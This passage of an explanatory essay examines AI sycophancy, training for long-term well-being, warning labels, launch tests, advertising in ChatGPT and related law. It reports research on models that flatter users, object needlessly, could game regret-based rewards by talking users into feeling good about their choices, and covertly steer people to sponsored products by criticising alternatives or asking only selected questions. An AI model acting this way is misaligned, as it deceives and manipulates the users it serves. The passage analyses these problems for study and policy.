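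The simulated sister may also differ from a real one, because the model bases her on what it has learned, including any stereotypes. The researchers trained a separate model for each type of question, so the results don't show how one assistant would do on all of them, or in a long chat with memory switched on.

### When a model disagrees too much

A model that criticises everyone can get a perfect score on a test that measures only undue agreement. PlurPO had a milder version of this problem. On the Reddit posts, it was more likely to blame users whom the forum had cleared.

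Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how often users are in the wrong. Suppose 20 of every 100 people who ask about a conflict are at fault. Reducing undue approval from 75% to 34% means the assistant wrongly excuses about seven of them instead of 15. If the same training makes it criticise an additional 10% of the 80 who did nothing wrong, it wrongly blames eight more people, which cancels the gain if both errors are equally bad. This harm is easy to miss in test sets where most users are at fault.

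Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tested models on pairs of posts describing the same conflict from opposite sides. A consistent model should blame one narrator and clear the other. The model trained with PlurPO cleared both narrators in 26.6% of pairs, down from 62.9%, and blamed both at a similar rate, so its errors no longer favoured the user. If both rates were near a quarter, the model still contradicted itself on about half of the conflicts.

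Training can produce needless disagreement in the same way it can produce flattery. If it rewards objections, the model may learn to object regardless of the facts. The café owner might correct his figures, ask again and get a warning about a trivial cost. He would then have little reason to believe the assistant's next warning. A good test therefore includes sound plans and users who have done nothing wrong, and counts criticism of them as failure.

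### Optimising for well-being

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose that every provider offer at least one mode trained and evaluated for users' long-term well-being. Users would opt in and choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. The assistant would briefly justify any disagreement, and the user could overrule it. Training would reward later outcomes, such as less regret or progress towards the user's own goals.

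The main obstacle is working out which answers produced those outcomes. Suppose the new mode improves people's well-being by 0.05 standard deviations over a month of 30 conversations. With 6,400 people per group, a developer could detect that the mode as a whole helps. But if each conversation contributed equally, detecting the effect of one conversation would take about 5.8 million people per group. Developers need to know which answers to reward in training, so they fall back on signals that arrive immediately, such as a thumbs-up.

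Later outcomes are also proxies. A model trained to reduce regret might advise everyone against risky decisions, since someone who never opens a café can't regret its failure. It might also learn to persuade users afterwards that their decisions had turned out well. Combining reported regret with facts, such as whether the business is still solvent, would make this harder, but users would have to share more about their lives.

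An optional mode avoids imposing anyone's idea of a good life, but it may not reach the people who need it most. Few people change settings, and someone who enjoys being flattered is unlikely to ask for a coach. People who choose the mode will already differ from other users, so to measure its effect, a developer would have to offer it to a random group and compare everyone in that group with everyone outside it. Anderson and colleagues also point out that the best outcome may sometimes be less use of the assistant, which conflicts with how companies earn money from it.

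### Warning people about flattery

A warning label is much cheaper than retraining. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested three labels with 2,610 people. Each person discussed a real conflict from their own life with a version of GPT-4o that took their side. One group saw no label, and the others saw one in a banner that stayed above the chat. The mildest label only identified the chatbot as an AI. A stronger one added that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and the strongest also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

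The mildest label had no detectable effect. The other two lowered people's trust in the chatbot and their rating of its objectivity by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, and made them less likely to want to use it again. But people were still about as convinced they had been right, and about as unwilling to repair the relationship.

The evidence for "no influence" is weaker than the title suggests. The team decided in advance that 0.15 standard deviations was the smallest benefit worth having. The plausible benefit of the two explicit labels reached 0.19 and 0.20 for people's belief that they were right, so the experiment can't rule out a small improvement. It does rule out a benefit of 0.15 from the strongest label for willingness to repair the relationship, where the label's estimated effect was almost exactly zero. In the live experiment published in *Science*, this willingness differed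 by about 0.26 standard deviations between people who used flattering chatbots and those who used critical ones.

The labels may have failed because people still felt just as understood and cared for. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work through those feelings, while a label appeals to deliberate judgement. People may also accept that a chatbot flatters users in general but still think it is right about them. A company that relies on a label could therefore see trust ratings fall, conclude that users are on their guard, and leave the flattery in place.

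### Making behaviour tests a condition of launch

None of these remedies helps if a team can ignore a bad result because the A/B test looks good, as OpenAI did with its testers' doubts about GPT-4o. To prevent this, a company can set limits before it sees any results and refuse to launch a version that exceeds them. For an assistant, the limits should cover both undue approval and needless criticism, so that a team can't reduce one by increasing the other. For a feed, they could cover the share of hostile or extreme posts near the top, measured on recorded histories.

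The test needs enough cases to detect a rise as small as its limit. If the current model wrongly approves in 20% of cases, testing each version on 1,000 cases will reliably detect a rise of about five percentage points. Detecting a rise of three points takes about 2,800 cases per version. Rare failures require far more, because a model with a true failure rate of 0.3%, or 3,000 per million conversations, could still show no failures in 1,000 cases.

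Such a rule will sometimes block a harmless update, because checking 20 measures produces false alarms just as checking 20 groups of users does. If the team repeats every failed test on new cases and blocks the launch only after a second failure, the chance of wrongly blocking an update falls from 64% to about 5%. But the team will also miss more real problems. If one test catches a problem 80% of the time, requiring two failures catches it only 64% of the time, so for the most serious harms a single failure should stop the launch until someone has read the answers.

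The test also loses its value if developers train on it, because a model can learn to handle familiar Reddit quarrels without becoming more candid about business plans. Each launch therefore needs new test cases written by people who don't train the model, including some that involve memory and long conversations. The final decision should rest with someone whose own targets don't include the number of sessions.

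## Advertising, company promises and legal duties

A company's willingness to block a launch that increases sessions depends partly on how it earns its money.

### What each source of income rewards

Suppose an answer costs $0.002 to generate. A subscriber who pays $20 a month brings in the same amount whether she asks ten questions or a thousand, so each additional answer reduces the company's profit. With advertising, suppose one answer in five carries an ad, 1% of the people who see an ad click on it, and the advertiser pays $4 per click. An additional answer then brings in

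0.2 × 0.01 × $4 = $0.008

or $0.006 after costs. Commissions reward purchases instead. A 3% commission on a $120 pair of running shoes comes to $3.60, as much as the ads on 450 answers, and the company earns nothing if the assistant tells the runner that her old pair is fine.

A company that sells subscriptions still has an incentive to flatter users. People may renew because the assistant is pleasant to talk to, and those who rarely open it are more likely to cancel. But subscriptions give the company no reason to stretch a two-minute answer to twenty minutes.

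The effect of advertising depends on what advertisers pay for. OpenAI's guide for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT*, lists payment per view or per click and suggests a starting bid of $3–5 per click. By the end of August 2026, most campaigns used bidding for clicks or for outcomes such as sales, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Payment per view rewards long conversations on any subject. Payment per click or sale makes a short comparison of running shoes worth more than an hour about a divorce, so it may push an assistant towards shopping more than towards longer conversations, although longer use still creates more chances to show an ad.

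### The argument over time spent

Anthropic, which develops the assistant Claude, argues in *Claude is a space to think* that even ads kept separate from the answers give a company a reason to increase time spent and return visits, although the most useful conversation may be a short one. It also expects advertising to expand once revenue targets depend on it. The blogger Reece (2026) made a similar point about OpenAI's plans, writing that a company making money from ads finds it hard not to optimise for more of them.

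OpenAI replies that losing users' trust would cost it more than extra ads would earn. Its head of monetisation, Benji Shomair, ranks user trust first, value to users second and value to advertisers third, according to AdExchanger's *In OpenAI’s Ad Business, Advertisers Come Third*. The company also earns money from subscriptions and business customers, who pay to get work done and gain little from an assistant that prolongs it.

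The response to Anthropic's marketing offers some support for the idea that users' trust is good for business. After its Super Bowl commercials mocked ads in chatbots, Claude's daily downloads rose from about 63,000 in January to a peak of about 225,000 in mid-February, and its daily active users rose by 11%. But a Super Bowl commercial brings in users whatever its message, so these figures don't show how many people came because Claude had no ads.

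The evidence that assistants are showing more ads is stronger than the evidence that they are designed to keep people using them longer. The market intelligence firm Sensor Tower estimates that ads per US user per hour rose 105% between April and late July 2026 (Sheena, 2026, *OpenAI lays out ad-credit policies*), as expected for a new business finding advertisers. OpenAI therefore earned more from each hour of use, which could either reduce the pressure to increase usage or make increasing it more attractive. Digiday's *OpenAI would like to remind marketers* suggests judging the company by what it does when its $2.5 billion ad revenue target becomes harder to reach.

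### What OpenAI promised and what it has done

OpenAI published its principles on January 16, 2026, in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*. It promised not to let ads influence answers, to label ads and keep them separate, and to keep conversations private from advertisers. Users would be able to turn off personalisation and would always have some way to avoid ads. The company also wrote, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT."

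OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, for adults on the free tier and the $8-a-month Go tier. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that free users can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day. In March the company reported no effect on its measures of trust, but it did not publish the measures or the results. By October 21, ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

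The system that picks ChatGPT's ads works much like a feed, but it uses the conversation instead of the viewing history. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* describes the steps. A language model called the orchestrator reads the conversation and writes search queries. If someone asks about a trip to Yosemite and then about a shoe brand, the orchestrator might write "shoes appropriate for hiking trip". The system retrieves matching ads, filters and scores them, and enters the highest-scoring ones in an auction. It can also return no ad.

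The auction weights each bid by relevance, and the winner pays a price based on the runner-up's score. OpenAI hasn't published the formula, but usually the score is bid × relevance. If a compression sock seller bids $4 with a relevance of 0.5, its score is 2.0. A physiotherapy app maker that bids $3 with a relevance of 0.8 scores 2.4 and wins. It pays $2.50, the lowest bid that would have matched the sock seller's score.

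OpenAI has kept the principles but loosened some of the limits it set for the test:

- In January it planned to show ads relevant to the current conversation. It now also uses past chats when personalisation is on. In AdExchanger's *How OpenAI Decides Which ChatGPT Ads To Show You*, the company's head of ads engineering, Asad Awan, describes how a discount on hiking shoes might appear while someone is revising a work email.
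- During the test, ads could not appear near topics such as health, mental health or politics. In August, OpenAI allowed some health and finance ads, as Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, reports, adding that the ad rules had changed four times since March. The company still excludes conversations about a user's own mental health, but may allow ads when someone is learning about mental illness in general.
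- In February, it promised guardrails against narrow targeting. By August it offered custom audiences, an industry term for groups that advertisers define, often from their own customer lists. This needn't reveal any chats to advertisers, but it does let them aim at particular people.
- In September it began testing Sponsored Agents, which let a user who clicks an ad talk to an agent sponsored by the business, according to OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*.

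Anthropic promises that Claude will show no sponsored links and that advertisers will not influence its answers. The company earns its money from subscriptions and business contracts. The promise isn't permanent, since Anthropic commits only to being open about its reasons if it needs to revisit the decision. Anthropic also wants Claude to handle purchases that users ask for, but doesn't say in its statement whether it would accept commissions on them.

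### Which promises outsiders can check

| Promise | What an outsider can do | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI labels ads and separates them from answers | Look at the screen | Little |
| Some tiers, and Claude, have no ads | Use the product | Paid influence without a visible ad |
| No ads in sensitive conversations | Run many test conversations | How the classifier treats real users |
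| Advertisers don't see chats | Ask advertisers what reports they receive | How OpenAI handles the data internally |
| Ads don't influence answers | Compare how often answers recommend advertisers | Training data, instructions and rewards |
| No optimising for time spent | Very little | Training rewards and launch decisions |

The promise about answers matters most and is only partly testable. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that users can't tell whether a company has tuned answers to favour a product, because they have no access to the training data or methods. An outsider could still ask the same shopping questions before and after a brand starts advertising and compare how often it is recommended. Detecting a rise from 20% to 25% takes about 1,000 answers in each period, by the usual statistical rule. But the brand may also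 have launched a better product or received more press coverage, so the tester would need to compare it with similar brands that didn't advertise.

OpenAI says that it keeps the orchestrator separate from the model that writes answers. This removes the most direct way for ads to influence the answers. Ads could still affect them, even without any exchange between the two models, if the team responsible for answers had to meet a shared target, such as increasing the number of conversations about shopping.

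"Not optimising for time spent" also needs a definition, because a company could leave time out of its training rewards and still choose between model versions by how often users return. OpenAI examined usage patterns in its A/B tests of GPT-4o, so an auditor would need to see the launch criteria as well as the training rewards.

### What sponsored answers do to choices

The best experiment with real people is Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026). The researchers had 2,012 readers of e-books choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495, using either a search page or a chatbot built on one of five leading models. They secretly made a random fifth of the books "sponsored", then asked participants whether they had noticed any bias and which books the system had favoured. The detection score in the table is the share of the books a participant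 named that were sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

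The difference between the search page and the neutral chatbot could be due to chance. The instruction to persuade had a larger effect. Compared with the search page, it led about half of the people who would otherwise have picked an unsponsored book to choose a sponsored one. OpenAI's labelled ads below an answer are closer to the neutral chatbot, if OpenAI keeps its promise about the answers. A Sponsored Agent is closer to the labelled persuasive chatbot, although its users have chosen to click an ad and know which business is behind it.

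The persuading chatbots rarely lied outright. They described sponsored books in 67 more words than the others and added far more caveats to unsponsored books. Criticizing the alternatives was more strongly associated with successful persuasion than praising the sponsored book. A tester who checks only the claims about the sponsor's product would therefore miss much of the bias.

Labels may have helped more than the main result suggests. The fall from 61.2% to 55.5% was not statistically significant, but the published errors are consistent with anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of one. The two versions also ran in separate studies a few weeks apart, which makes the comparison less reliable. An earlier experiment, *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), put ads inside a chatbot's answers with a disclosure modelled on Google's. Of 60 participants, 27 noticed the disclosure, four clicked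 on it and 29 did neither. One participant kept asking the chatbot to remove product links from a cover letter.

Because Salvi and colleagues chose the sponsored books at random, they did not test whether people ended up with worse products. Participants could swap their book for $1, and between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between versions. The researchers take this as a sign of genuine conviction, but most people in every version preferred a dollar to a book that cost $7.40 on average, so not many of them can have valued their choice highly. When participants learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about five percentage points in the persuasion versions and about one point on the search page.

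In *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (2026), Wu, Liu and colleagues tested what models do when a sponsor's interest conflicts with the user's. According to Feedbagel's *Study Finds Most AI Chatbots Prioritize Ad Revenue Over User Welfare*, Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a more expensive sponsored product 83% of the time, and GPT-5.1 brought up sponsored options that disrupted a purchase 94% of the time. The test situations were constructed to give the company a reason to favour the sponsor, so these rates don't show that any commercial assistant receives instructions to do so. And as *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) points out, a model's choice of product doesn't measure how much a person would benefit from it.

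Users may be able to counter a model's preference for sponsored products. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated Wu and colleagues' experiments on twelve models and found that a user request of about thirty tokens removed this preference in all of them, but it found no such remedy for sponsored products that were harmful in themselves. Users must also suspect a bias before they would make the request, and most of Salvi and colleagues' participants didn't.

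An assistant can also favour a sponsor through the questions it asks. *Selective Elicitation* examines this with simulated shoppers. If an assistant asks the runner about cushioning but never about her budget, it can honestly recommend an expensive shoe based on everything she said. A check of the final recommendation alone would find nothing wrong.

### Duties for feeds

A company's public promises can have legal force in the United States because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers. Facebook settled with the FTC over its privacy promises in 2011, and a later case led to a $5 billion penalty in 2019. Most legal duties for ranking and chatbots come from more specific rules.

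The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain the main criteria their recommenders use and why those criteria matter. It bars them from using profiles to target ads at minors, and from using sensitive data such as health information to target ads at anyone. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling, assess risks to minors and to users' mental well-being, and reduce those risks, if necessary by changing the ranking. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

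In February 2026, the European Commission applied these duties to addictive design, reaching the preliminary view that TikTok had broken the law through infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and its highly personalised recommender. The Commission said TikTok had paid too little attention to signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent in the app at night. It suggested switching off infinite scroll after a time, adding effective breaks and adapting the recommender. A preliminary finding lets the company respond before any final decision, but this one shows that regulators can treat a ranking system's objective as a risk in itself.

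Dozens of US states have sued Meta over features that they say kept children hooked. In August 2026, Meta reached a settlement with US attorneys general that requires it to change its products. A settlement can cover design choices that no statute mentions, but it binds only the company that signs it, so Meta's agreement does not apply to TikTok or OpenAI.

### Duties for chatbots

California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for dealing with users' suicidal thoughts. When operators know a user is a minor, they must also take steps to prevent sexually explicit material and remind the user at least every three hours to take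 a break. People harmed by a violation can sue.

The law doesn't restrict training on engagement. An early version would have required operators to take reasonable steps against unpredictable rewards and encouraging more use, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill.

China's rules on human-like AI services took effect in July 2026 and deal more directly with attachment. In a December 2025 draft, the country's internet regulator proposed banning providers from aiming to replace users' social lives or make them dependent. Providers would also have to watch for signs of dependence, step in when they found them, and remind people to pause after two hours of continuous use. A company operating in China has to check each point against the final text. A duty to watch for dependence would affect the system's memory as well as its wording, because the provider would need to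 follow a user across conversations.

### Between the two sets of rules

Suppose a 15-year-old runner asks the assistant in her video app about her calf. It remembers her last race, reassures her, shows three videos and places an ad below them. The system that chooses the videos is clearly a recommender system under the Digital Services Act. The reassurance is harder to classify because the Act defines an online platform by its role in spreading what users post, and the company's own model wrote this text. A standalone chatbot that publishes no users' posts may not be an online platform, although its search function could fall under the rules for search engines.

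When users exercise their right to a feed without profiling, the order of their videos should no longer depend on their history, but the assistant may still use saved information about them when it recommends a video in conversation. A company could prevent this by applying the user's choice to both the feed and the assistant.

In California, the three-hour reminder applies to conversations with a companion chatbot. A user who watches videos for two hours and chats about them for 90 minutes has been in the app for three and a half hours, but the conversation hasn't reached three hours. The law also exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service. An assistant that sells shoes, remembers a user's injuries and chats about the user's day would be hard to fit into that exemption, though the company might argue that it qualifies.

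Rules on labelling and breaks also have little effect on the quality of the assistant's advice. The café owner's assistant could identify itself as an AI, place a clearly labelled ad for a business loan below its answer, and still praise a plan that loses £3,500. If no advertiser paid for the praise, neither California's law nor OpenAI's advertising principles would clearly prohibit it.
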